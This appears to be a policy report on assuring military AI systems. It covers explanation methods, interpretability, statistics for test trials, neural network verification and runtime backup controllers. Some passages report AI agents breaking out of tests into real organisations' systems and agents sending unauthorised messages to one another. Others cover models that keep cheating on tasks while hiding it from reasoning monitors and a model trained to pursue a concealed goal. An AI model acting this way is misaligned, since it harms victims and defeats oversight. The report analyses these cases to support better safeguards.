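Victims may never learn that an AI agent has accessed their systems, and a company that doubts they will notice has less financial reason to prevent it. On 15 October, India's cybersecurity agency said that agents under test had read confidential records at Indian organisations. None of the organisations had noticed, and an AI company had reported the intrusion in every case, according to Reuters' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms' live systems, government says* (2026). OpenAI had apologised to Australia in September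 after its agents accessed four government websites. iAfrica's *India Says AI Agents From Multiple Providers Accessed Personal and Confidential Data* notes that governments depend on companies to disclose such cases voluntarily. The known incidents may therefore be only some of those that occurred.

The companies made substantial changes afterwards:

- OpenAI now requires reasoning monitors in training and tests where models at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff must pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. The company also built more isolated test computers and paused some training.
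- Anthropic paused its cyber tests and some higher-risk training. It built software that blocks escape attempts before they run and alerts a person. It also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify the isolation, confirm that tasks are solvable, state the limits in the model's instructions and monitor each run.

Both accounts come from the companies themselves. They suggest that the developers now consider their earlier precautions inadequate and could pay for better ones without public help. This is a stronger argument for liability or compulsory safeguards for hazardous tests than for research grants. The case for grants is better where little is known, as with systems of several agents. In 2025 Kraprayoon warned that agents might coordinate covertly, and the agents' unauthorised messages were central to the Hugging Face attack,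 but the conference count includes only 45 papers on such systems.

### Tools with many buyers

Any business whose AI agent reads emails or websites needs protection against prompt injection, an instruction hidden in the text that makes the agent act against its owner's wishes. Many of these businesses also want software that records what an agent does and stops it when it exceeds its task. A supplier can sell both products to banks, hospitals and software companies as well as governments.

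Large security companies have bought start-ups in this field. Cisco acquired Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks acquired Protect AI in 2025. These purchases show that the buyers expect customers, but they are not evidence that the products stop a determined attacker. The UK government's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* counts more than 50 large multinationals among the suppliers it considers important for bringing AI security to businesses. Such a market can develop as far as the one for conventional software security, which has 93 specialist suppliers in Britain and 867 firms that offer it alongside other services.

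The general claim that companies invest too little is weak for these tools. Customers want them, investors fund them, and Anthropic built a new monitor within weeks once it had a strong reason to. The narrower claim that developers and their contractors did too little to protect outsiders is stronger. There may also be a shortage of defences against hostile states, which cost far more to develop than protection against ordinary criminals. Kraprayoon suggested that companies may fail to coordinate on these defences unless somebody signals clear demand for them. An advance market commitment would signal that demand.

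### Tools with few buyers

The measures of private effort provide almost no information about tools that only armed forces and intelligence agencies need. A classified benchmark, meaning a secret set of test questions or images with known answers, will not appear in a conference paper, and a survey of assurance firms may miss it too. Such a benchmark could therefore exist even if the data show none.

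The state is the only customer for such a benchmark, so a shortage would suggest that public purchasing had failed rather than that companies had spent too little on research.

Companies may supply some of the tools for sensor-specific tests but not others. Suppose testers need to know whether a drone's model recognises vehicles at night through an infrared camera. Carmakers also want to detect things in the dark, so a company might profitably sell software that simulates infrared images. But no carmaker needs recordings of an enemy's missile launcher taken with that particular camera. An official should buy the simulator at the commercial price and pay separately for the recordings.

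Certification evidence for weapons is also too specific to sell widely. It might be test results showing that one version of one missile's guidance software stays within approved limits. The manufacturer will collect these results if the contract requires them and include the cost in its price, so a subsidy would add little. It would add more if it paid for general methods of deciding how many trials such a certificate needs, because every manufacturer could use them and no manufacturer could keep the benefit to itself.

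The best public sign of an unmet military need is the Vals experiment, in which commercial models did badly at identifying targets. An armed force that wants a model for this would have to pay for test data and for fixing the model, which might still not be good enough.

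## Can explanations help operators and testers judge a system?

An explanation is useful to an analyst or tester only if it reflects what the model computed and improves their judgment of the system. The evidence so far is discouraging for displays that show operators why a model chose a label, but better for tools that help testers look for faults.

### Dividing the credit for a label

Feature attribution divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input. Suppose the drone also carries a thermal camera, and its model gives each vehicle a score between 0 and 1 for being a tank. A program hides the vehicle's heat, its shape or both, and records the score each time:

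| What the model receives | Tank score |
|---|---|
| Neither heat nor shape | 0.2 |
| Heat alone | 0.5 |
| Shape alone | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.9 |

Heat adds 0.3 if it comes first, but 0.5 if the model already has the shape. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with this kind of problem in 1953, when he worked out how to divide a team's winnings among its members. His method averages what each member adds over every order in which the members could join:

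φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for feature i, n is the number of features, and v(S) is the model's score when it receives only the features in the group S. The sum covers every group S that leaves out feature i, including the empty group. With two features there are two possible orders, so each has a weight of one half:

Heat: ½ × (0.5 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.4) = 0.4

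Shape: ½ × (0.4 − 0.2) + ½ × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.3

The credits add up to 0.7, the rise from 0.2 to 0.9. Heat and shape together raise the score by 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the formula splits that extra 0.2 equally between them.

Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so practical software groups pixels into patches and tries only a sample. The program also has to replace any heat it removes, because a thermal image can't lack heat. If it used an average engine temperature instead of a cold one, and the score for shape alone rose from 0.4 to 0.6, heat would receive 0.3 and shape 0.4. Shape would then be the more important feature, even though the model and the vehicle hadn't changed.

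Gradient methods are faster. They measure how much the score would change if one pixel became slightly brighter. This can mislead when a score has levelled off. If the tank score stops rising once an engine reaches 60°C, a small change to an engine at 90°C makes no difference, and heat gets no credit even if it decided the label. A method called integrated gradients starts from a baseline image, such as one with a cold engine, and adds up the gradients as that image gradually turns into the real one:

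IGᵢ = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢ dα

where F is the model's score, x is the real image, b is the baseline and α runs from 0 to 1. The baseline is again somebody's choice.

An attribution can show that a model gives the right answer for a bad reason. The Georgia Tech Research Institute (GTRI, 2024), which works on trustworthy AI with the US National Security Agency, describes programs that seemed good at recognising fish but were relying on the anglers' hands and the water in the background.

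### Maps that ignore the model

A heat map can look sensible even when it has almost nothing to do with the model. Some heat maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without recognizing tanks or any other object. They look sensible because people expect the important pixels to lie along the tank's outline.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether these maps depend on what a model has learned. They replaced a trained image model's learned numbers with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and drew a new map at each step. The damaged model could no longer recognise anything, so a map that explained its recognition should have changed completely. The maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM, which draws a coarse map from one of the model's last layers, changed. Guided backpropagation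 and a combination of it with Grad-CAM produced nearly the same map however many layers the researchers randomised.

The map produced by integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomised several parts of the model, but the pixels it marked as counting for and against the label no longer matched those in the original map. An analyst comparing the two maps by eye could have missed the difference.

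In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels on the training pictures and trained a new model until it had memorised more than 95 per cent of them. The model did no better than chance on new pictures. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, as if the digit's shape had mattered.

Later researchers have repeated the tests on other methods and models. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that all the methods it tried responded to randomisation, except those that alter the gradients as they pass through the model, such as guided backpropagation. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) reports that every method it compared passed, though on a small network and artificial images. The drone uses an object detector, which has to find vehicles as well as name them. *Sanity Checks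 for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) concluded that the result depends more on the detector than on the explanation method. A tester therefore can't rely on other people's results and should run the check on the model she has.

The check takes little effort, and a buyer could reasonably require it before paying for an explanation display. But passing it proves little, because a map that changes when someone breaks the model may still highlight the wrong pixels when the model is working. An enemy may also attack the map itself, since researchers have shown that small changes to an image can alter the explanation.

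### Models that people can read

Another approach is to build a model that needs no separate explanation. A checklist might give a vehicle 3 points for a long barrel, 2 for tracks and 1 for a hot engine, and label it a tank if the total is 4 or more. The analyst can check each item against the picture. A tester can see before any trial that a tracked excavator will count as a tank if its arm looks like a barrel.

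Cynthia Rudin (2019) made the best-known case for interpretable models in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argued that if an explanation matched a complicated model in every case, it would equal the model and nobody would need the original, so every simplified explanation must be wrong in some cases. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time misdescribes it in one case out of ten, and the user doesn't know which. Rudin also showed two nearly identical heat maps of a picture of a husky, one marking the evidence that it was a husky and the other the evidence that it was a flute.

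Cynthia Rudin disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. In criminal justice, a few rules about age and past offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary score used in American courts. She wanted organisations to avoid black boxes in high-stakes decisions whenever a readable model performs as well.

Critics can object that the checklist only moves the problem to another image model, the one trained on examples to find the barrel in the picture. Rudin's group answers this by building image models that compare parts of a picture with typical parts from the training photographs. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents a more recent design that keeps the contributions of different image patches separate up to the final label. The design's heat map passes the randomisation test, but the design loses some accuracy.

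There is also evidence that people don't always use readable models well. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate flat prices with a model's help. Those who could see a simple model's workings were better at predicting its output but worse at noticing its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much to look at.

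Rudin's argument is strongest for data whose columns already have clear meanings, such as maintenance records and personnel files. It is much weaker for the agent that summarises intelligence reports, because nobody has an interpretable model that can do that job. For that task, the choice is between explaining a large model imperfectly and not using one.

### Looking inside large models

Interpretability research on a large model usually goes in stages:

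1. Researchers feed the model many texts or images and record its activations, the intermediate numbers that each layer passes to the next.
2. They look for patterns in the activations that stand for something recognisable, such as tracks in sand. A popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second model that learns to rewrite the activations as a mixture of a few patterns from a large dictionary. Researchers call these patterns features.
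3. They check a feature by changing it. If the tank score falls from 0.9 to 0.4 when they suppress the "tracks in sand" feature, the feature helped to cause the label.
4. They trace how features in one layer affect those in the next. A connected set of features that does a particular job is called a circuit.

Changing a model's internal features and observing the effect on its output gives stronger evidence of how it works than a heat map does. Lindsey and colleagues did this with one of Anthropic's Claude models in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). When the model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, a feature for Texas became active before the model answered Austin. When the researchers replaced that feature with one for another state, the model gave that state's capital instead.

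The same study gives a good reason to distrust a model's account of itself. When Claude was asked to add 36 and 59, it used one path to estimate the answer's size and another to find the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one, as taught in school. The researchers reported that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even short prompts could take hours of work, whereas an intelligence agency would need to explain decisions based on 400 reports.

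*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (2025), from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports a more direct negative result. It compared how well sparse autoencoders and a linear probe spot users with harmful intentions. A linear probe is a simple formula trained to detect one thing from a model's raw activations. The probe did better on unfamiliar kinds of request, where a security tool matters most, and the team decided to put less effort into sparse autoencoders. The result counts against one tool, but it is mildly encouraging for testers because a probe is cheaper and easier to build.

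Internal access has also helped people find a planted fault. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed goal and gave it to four teams without telling them the goal. The three teams that had the model's weights (its learned numbers) and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Both the training data and the internal analysis helped, so the exercise doesn't show how much interpretability contributed on its own. It does suggest that government testers who can only question a model are poorly equipped to find such faults.

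DARPA's 2026 research guide says that many interpretability methods still show only that a feature was associated with a decision, not that the feature caused it, and that the methods do not yet scale to larger models and more varied uses.

### Written reasoning as evidence

Many language models now write out their reasoning before they answer. A monitor can read this reasoning quickly, without access to the model's internals. OpenAI has relied more heavily on such monitors since its agents attacked Hugging Face. How much the monitors catch depends on whether the written reasoning reflects what drives the model's behaviour.

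A model's written reasoning often leaves out what decided its answer. Chen and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25 per cent of these cases, and the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. An analyst who read the reasoning would usually have seen a plausible argument with no sign that the hint had decided the answer.

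Training can make a model's written reasoning a worse guide to its behaviour. Researchers at OpenAI found in 2025 that reading a model's reasoning exposed far more cheating on programming tasks than watching its actions alone. When they penalised the model for writing about cheating, it kept cheating but stopped writing about it. In another 2025 study, OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research found passages in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 that people could barely understand. Korbak and colleagues, from several frontier developers and research institutes, warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that developers could lose this source of evidence if their training methods no longer kept the reasoning readable.

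The decline is not inevitable. In *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025), Guan and colleagues at OpenAI found that monitors generally did better when models reasoned at greater length, and that the training runs they examined had not made the reasoning much less useful. OpenAI was assessing its own models, and later ones may differ. A cautious agency would investigate if an agent wrote that it planned to ignore a report, but would treat the absence of suspicious reasoning as only weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

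### DARPA's Explainable AI programme

DARPA's Explainable AI programme, which ran from 2017 to 2021, was the largest documented public effort to test explanations on people. It ended the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its results mostly concern older kinds of AI. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha wrote that the programme aimed to create systems that users could understand and "appropriately" trust.

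DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $17.4 million for the programme in the 2018 financial year, $18.8 million in 2019 and a request for $26.1 million in 2020. These amounts total about $62 million over three years, and the full cost was probably higher. Oregon State University's *Pulling back the curtain on neural networks* mentions a $7.1 million grant for its team, and Daigle (2017), in *Team investigates artificial intelligence, machine learning in DARPA project*, reported a contract of nearly $8 million for a team led by Charles River Analytics.

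*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021), the agency's own retrospective, describes where the program fell short of its plans. Eleven teams built explainable systems, a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory evaluated the results. DARPA had hoped that the psychologists would produce a computer model of how explanations work, but this proved too ambitious. It had also planned to test the systems on common problems, but later let teams work on a wider range. That made sense for exploration, but it means that nobody can rank the methods against one another.

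About 12,700 people took part in the user studies, including 1,900 whom researchers guided through the experiment. MIT Lincoln Laboratory researchers later searched the literature and found that fewer than 1 per cent of papers on explainable AI had tested their methods on people.

*Explainable AI (XAI)*, a briefing by Turek, the programme's last manager, summarised when explanations worked. Users preferred systems that explained their decisions. Explanations improved performance only if the task was hard enough for people to need help, and they were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. They could also do harm by giving people too much to interpret. For self-driving cars, letting users advise the system raised their trust much more than explanations did.

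Some of the best results came from tools for developers and testers. One team's method compared the evidence behind a classification with the evidence the model had used in training, and corrected the label when the two didn't match. This slightly raised accuracy in telling similar types of aircraft apart, from 87.5 to 88.9 per cent, without needing a human reader. Another team built a tool for finding backdoors in image models. In 2020, a person using it did better than the automated systems of the time.

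The Oregon researchers found that the procedure people followed mattered as much as the software. People using their tools found some flaws in an AI's reasoning, but they found markedly more when they followed a structured routine modelled on the army's after-action review, in which soldiers go over what happened in an operation and why. A test unit could adopt this routine at almost no cost.

The retrospective concluded that different users need different explanations and that it was still difficult to measure how effective an explanation is. The programme collected its software and papers in a public toolkit, XAITK. DARPA has since returned to the subject in AI Forge, with more emphasis on what causes a model's behaviour.

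### When explanations change decisions

An explanation helps an operator if it makes her more likely to accept correct labels and reject wrong ones. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested this with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered law-school admission questions, with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. Some saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighted words.

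Earlier studies had often used an AI much more accurate than its users. In one that Bansal and colleagues cite, people spotted fake hotel reviews 51 per cent of the time alone and 75 per cent with the AI's help, but the AI alone scored 87 per cent. When people and the AI are about equally accurate, each has a chance to correct the other.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 per cent of the time and the AI 84 per cent. Together they reached 89 per cent when people saw the AI's confidence, and 88 per cent when they also saw highlighted words, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on the other tasks either, even when experts wrote them. For beer reviews and law-school questions, the usual explanations made people more accurate when the AI was right but less accurate when it was wrong.

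Average accuracy can stay the same while the errors become more serious. Suppose the drone's analyst reviews 1,000 labels, 900 of them correct. If an explanation persuades her to accept 18 more of the correct labels and 18 more of the wrong ones, her overall accuracy doesn't change. But if those correct labels concern parked trucks and the wrong ones concern ambulances, the explanation has made the system more dangerous.

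This seems to contradict DARPA's finding that explanations help most when the AI is wrong. The book reviews suggest a way to reconcile the two findings. Most of the AI's mistakes on the reviews were easy for people to spot, and highlighting the words behind its answer improved people's accuracy on those mistakes by 5 per cent. Vasconcelos and colleagues found something similar in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), where people solved mazes with an AI that sometimes gave bad directions. Explanations reduced blind acceptance when a maze was hard to solve unaided and the explanation made a wrong turn easy to see. Explanations help when checking them is much easier than doing the task, which is true of a highlighted route through a maze but may not be true of a coloured smudge on a truck.

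Other evidence also suggests that explanations in general do little to improve decisions. *Does explainable artificial intelligence improve human decisionmaking*, written by researchers including some at the US Army's research laboratory, found that people decided more accurately with an AI's prediction, but there was no conclusive evidence that adding an explanation helped further. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, and explanations made no significant difference.

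Most of these participants were members of the public doing short tasks for small payments. A trained analyst has more skill, more at stake and more labels to review. One of the larger experiments on a military task, Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Those who knew least about AI tended to distrust it, and those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much. But they were also civilians, and the study looked at reliance on AI in general, so it can't show whether a heat map would help a drone crew.

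### What people can use today

For an analyst watching the drone's labels, the best-supported aid is a confidence figure that testers have checked, so that about 80 per cent of the labels marked 80 per cent are correct. The testing has to be done in conditions like hers, because a model trained in the desert may give equally high figures in snow and be much less accurate. She also needs a warning when an image falls outside the range in which the model works. GTRI uses this idea to send unsuitable inputs to a different model, which can reduce false alarms.

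The officer who reads the agent's summary would gain more from links to the exact passages behind each sentence than from a paragraph about why the agent chose them, because she can check a passage in seconds. The links won't help her find a report that the agent left out, so she still needs another way to look for omissions, such as having a colleague read a random sample of the 400 reports.

Testers can do more than operators because they have time and can experiment. If a heat map highlights the tracks behind a truck, they may suspect that the model uses tracks to identify tanks. They can then erase the tracks from 200 photographs of trucks and run the model again. If it labels 180 of the original trucks as tanks but only 60 of the edited ones, they have found a shortcut, and this result doesn't depend on the heat map being right. With access to the weights, they can also train probes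 and search for backdoors. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that a model is free of faults, since nobody knows how many faults these tools miss.

An accident investigator needs the exact input, the exact version of the model and a log of what the system did. If the drone labelled an ambulance as a truck, she can rerun the model on the original image, then on copies with the snow removed from the red cross, to see whether the label changes. With an agent, she has to repeat each run many times because its output varies. Suppose 62 of 100 new summaries play down troop movements when a suspicious document is in the collection, but only 5 of 100 do without it. This is good evidence that the document is the cause, whatever reasons the agent gave.

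Failures that build up over hundreds of steps are harder to diagnose. DARPA lists finding their root causes without access to a model's internals as an unsolved research problem. If the agency rents its model and the developer has since withdrawn that version, the investigator can't rerun it. The agency would have to require in the contract that the developer keep every version it has supplied and make it available after an accident.

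## Can tests and proofs show that a system will work?

A commander deciding whether to field a drone needs to know how often it will fail. Testers can estimate this from a sample of trials. For some systems, engineers can also prove that a particular failure is impossible, or add a simple backup that takes over when the AI fails.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose the drone's model fails on a fraction p of the images it meets, and testers show it n images that they have picked independently and at random from the same conditions. The chance that it gets all of them right is (1 − p)ⁿ. The testers then look for the failure rate that would produce a perfect score only 5 per cent of the time:

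(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If a model completes n trials without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/n at the usual 95 per cent confidence level, because a model with a higher rate would pass all n trials less than 5 per cent of the time. After 300 clean trials, the bound is 1 per cent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the limit for the highest safety integrity level, takes about 30,000 clean trials.

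Good systems can easily fail such a test. A model that fails once in 20,000 images has half the failure rate the limit allows, but it has a 78 per cent chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. To have a 90 per cent chance of passing, a model could fail only about once in 285,000 images. Testers can accept one failure, but they then need about 47,000 trials to support the same bound.

The trials also have to be independent, and frames from the same drone video are not, because a model that recognises a truck in one frame will probably recognise it in the next. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of frames by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per flight and ρ measures how similar the results within a flight are, from 0 to 1. With 300 flights of 100 frames each and a ρ of 0.1, the 30,000 frames are equivalent to about 2,750 independent ones, and the bound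 rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 900.

### Snow, enemies and updates

Testing a model on 30,000 desert images without a failure provides no evidence about how it performs in snow. If a tenth of the drone's real images show snow and the model fails on 5 per cent of those, its overall failure rate is about 1 in 200, or 50 times the limit of 1 in 10,000 that the test seemed to establish. Testers can add other conditions, but 30,000 failure-free trials spread evenly over ten kinds of terrain and weather support a bound of only 1 in 1,000 for each.

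A random sample is an even worse guide when an enemy chooses the inputs. If only one paint scheme in 10,000 hides a tank from a model, that scheme barely affects the model's average failure rate, but an enemy with a copy of the model can search for it on a computer and use it every time.

Each update creates a new model that has not been tested. Testers can easily run it on the same photographs, but flight trials are harder to repeat. The photographs also become less informative if engineers have used the earlier results to tune the model.

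Testers may be able to reuse some of their old evidence after a model is updated. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023), a report on work for the Pentagon's operational test office, describes Bayesian methods for combining results from contractors' tests, simulations and military trials. In a common version, analysts give older evidence a weight between 0 and 1. If they give 20,000 clean trials of the old model a weight of 0.25, those trials count as 5,000, and testers need only 25,000 new ones to reach 30,000. The weight depends on how similar the analysts think the old and updated models are, and a team in a hurry to field the update will be tempted to set it too high.

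### How a verifier searches for a proof

A proof can cover every input in a region, including inputs that no tester would think of trying. An engineer who wants one must specify the network f, a region X of possible inputs and a set U of forbidden outputs. A program called a verifier then tries to show that

no x in X gives an output f(x) in U

or to find a counterexample. For the drone, X might contain every image that differs from one photograph of an ambulance by at most one brightness step per pixel. U would then contain every label except "ambulance".

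A tiny network is enough to show the method. It takes readings a and b from two altimeters, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and calculates a score y for how much they disagree:

h₁ = max(0, a − b)

h₂ = max(0, b − a)

y = h₁ + h₂

Many image networks use millions of units like h₁ and h₂, which output zero when their input is negative. Suppose engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 1.5.

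Bound propagation passes the range of possible inputs through the network one layer at a time. Since a − b lies between −1 and 1, h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 1. This bounds their sum between 0 and 2, which does not rule out 1.5. The bound is loose because the method treats h₁ and h₂ separately, although they can never both be above zero.

The verifier can tighten the bound by splitting the problem into cases. If a is at least as large as b, h₂ is zero, and if b is larger, h₁ is zero. In both cases, y is at most 1. The two cases cover every input, so the proof is complete.

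Solvers, which are general programs for logic and equations, can split the problem into cases in which every unit of the network is known to be on or off. Each case is then a set of linear equations and inequalities that they can solve exactly. But 30 undecided units can produce about a billion cases, so the best verifiers use a method called branch and bound. They use better bounds to settle as many units as they can, and split into cases only for the rest.

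### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare their verifiers each year in an international competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest one, held in July 2026. Eleven teams submitted tools, up from eight the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The main track had 3,373 problems, each with its own time limit.

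The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of these problems, or 94 per cent. It proved the required property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in 1,182. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that one researcher entered for comparison, still solved 46 per cent. Vibecheck, which researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months by having Claude write the code, came second. AI may therefore make verification tools cheaper to develop.

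The largest network had 138 million parameters, or learned numbers, and has been a competition problem since 2022. Some of its problems allowed a change to one pixel and others to all 150,528 input values. The difficulty of verifying a network depends on its design and the size of the input region, as well as on its parameter count. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, are especially hard to verify. The two image transformers in one set of problems had fewer than 80,000 parameters each, while large language models can have hundreds of billions. The α,β-CROWN team had made the image transformers small enough to verify, and they labelled only about 60 per cent of their test pictures correctly.

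Speed is a problem even with networks trained to be robust. Kaulen gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 problems, and it ran out of time on 5 per cent of them overall and 14 per cent for one network.

These networks also show how much training for a guarantee can reduce accuracy. One labelled 84 per cent of small photographs correctly, but the verifier could guarantee a correct label for only 66 per cent if each pixel's brightness could change by up to 2 steps out of 255. A similar network, trained to withstand changes of up to 8 steps, labelled 57 per cent correctly, and the verifier could guarantee a correct label for 35 per cent.

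Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for an incorrect one. By their count, one unfinished tool gave 955 answers that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, the fourth-placed tool gave 94 and the winner gave one. A buyer should therefore check an important proof with a second verifier. Ladner and colleagues eventually want every tool to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it.

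Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a drone's computer rounds each result. An output very close to a limit may therefore be safe in the proof but unsafe on the computer. The organisers had to write special rules for counterexamples this close to a limit.

### Choosing something worth proving

Engineers prove that a label stays the same within a region around particular photographs, because nobody can describe "every image of an ambulance" as a region of inputs. These regions can be very small. One set of competition problems covers camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre or a four-thousandth of a degree, far less than a drone moves in a light wind.

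Proofs are more useful when a network has a few inputs with clear physical meanings. A standard example is ACAS Xu, a set of networks that produce steering advice to help an aircraft avoid collisions. Each network has five inputs and about 13,000 parameters, so engineers can check its advice over whole ranges of distance, angle and speed.

Operators of critical systems have similar problems. One set of problems in the competition concerns neural networks that predict how electricity should flow through a grid. The verifier checks whether small changes in demand could make the predictions break limits on voltage, generator output or power lines by more than a fixed amount. Another set, from Collins Aerospace, concerns networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts. One requirement is that the estimate move in a consistent direction as certain sensor readings change.

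Companies have begun to sell these methods. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* (2026) explains how customers can run the winning verifier through MathWorks' commercial engineering software. University researchers developed the verifier, and MathWorks helped pay for the competition's computing time. This fits the economic argument that basic research on proofs needs public support more than finished verification products do.

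### Randomized smoothing

Large networks are hard to verify because a verifier has to analyse every layer. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) showed how to get a robustness guarantee without looking inside the network. A program adds different random noise to many copies of an image, runs the model on each, and uses the most common label as the answer.

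Let pA be the probability that the model gives a noisy copy the most common label, pB the probability of the next most common, and σ the strength of the noise. The answer can't change if an enemy alters the original image by less than

R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The function Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For 0.99 it gives 2.33, and for 0.01 it gives −2.33. If σ is 0.5, pA is 0.99 and pB is 0.01, then R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16.

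Cohen and colleagues derived the formula by finding the most vulnerable model. Suppose a model labels 99 per cent of noisy copies "tank", and an enemy changes the image by a distance δ. The most vulnerable such model has a flat boundary between "tank" and "bus", perpendicular to the direction of the enemy's change. Its share of "tank" labels falls to Φ(2.33 − δ/σ), which stays above one half as long as δ is less than 2.33σ, or 1.16 when σ is 0.5. Every other model that starts with 99 per cent "tank" labels is at least as safe.

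The program measures the distance by squaring the change in each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 1, then adding up the squares and taking the square root. At a distance of 1.16, an enemy could change 100 pixels by about 30 of 255 brightness steps each, or 1,000 pixels by about 9 each.

The program has to estimate pA from a sample, so the 3/n rule applies again. If the model labels all 300 noisy copies "tank", pA is at least about 0.99 with 95 per cent confidence. Ten thousand copies with the same label would raise that lower bound to 0.9997, but R would grow only to about 1.7.

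*LipNeXt* (2026), which presents a rival method, gives two reasons not to rely on smoothing. Certifying one image takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs of the model, and up to about 0.1 per cent of the certificates may be wrong. The paper describes even that error rate as too high for security-critical uses. A commander who accepts 95 per cent confidence in ordinary trials has little reason to reject smoothing because of its error rate, but the running time is a serious obstacle on a drone's small computer.

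Smoothing also reduces accuracy because the model has to label noisy images. In tests on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Cohen and his co-authors could guarantee a correct label for 37 per cent of images at a distance of 1. The smoothed model labelled 57 per cent correctly without an attack. Later researchers improved on these results by removing some of the noise before the model labels the image.

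The guarantee is that the label will stay the same, not that it is correct. If the model mistakes an ambulance for a truck, smoothing may certify the mistake. The guarantee also covers only small changes. Changing a 20-by-20-pixel square from black to white moves the image a distance of 20, about 17 times the radius in the example. Snow can change the image even more. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) extends the method to models that read both images and text, but the guarantee covers only the image, so an enemy could still alter the text.

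### A simple controller in reserve

Engineers don't have to prove that a learned controller is safe if a simpler one can always bring the aircraft back to a safe state. In runtime assurance, a monitor checks the learned controller's behavior and switches to a verified backup while the aircraft can still recover.

Suppose a drone must stay above 100 metres. It is descending at 20 metres per second, and its backup controller takes half a second to react, then slows the descent by 5 metres per second every second. The drone will fall v × t + v²/(2a) before it levels out, where v is its speed, t the reaction time and a the deceleration. That is 10 + 40 = 50 metres, so the monitor must switch to the backup at 150 metres or higher. Engineers can verify this calculation and the backup without knowing anything about the learned controller.

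The US Air Force already uses the idea to protect human pilots. Since 2014 many of its F-16 fighters have carried a system that predicts a crash into the ground and pulls the aircraft up if the pilot doesn't react. It has saved several pilots who had lost consciousness or become disoriented.

DARPA applied runtime assurance to neural networks in its Assured Autonomy programme, announced in 2017. In one project, engineers led by Darren Cofer of Collins Aerospace added several monitors and a verified safety system to an aircraft that taxied with the help of a neural network. In 2020 they reported that these additions kept the aircraft safe even when the network was faulty. Two years later, Cofer and his colleagues, including engineers from Boeing, reported a flight test of a collision-avoidance network with similar protection. The results are encouraging, but they come from the developers and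 cover narrow tasks.

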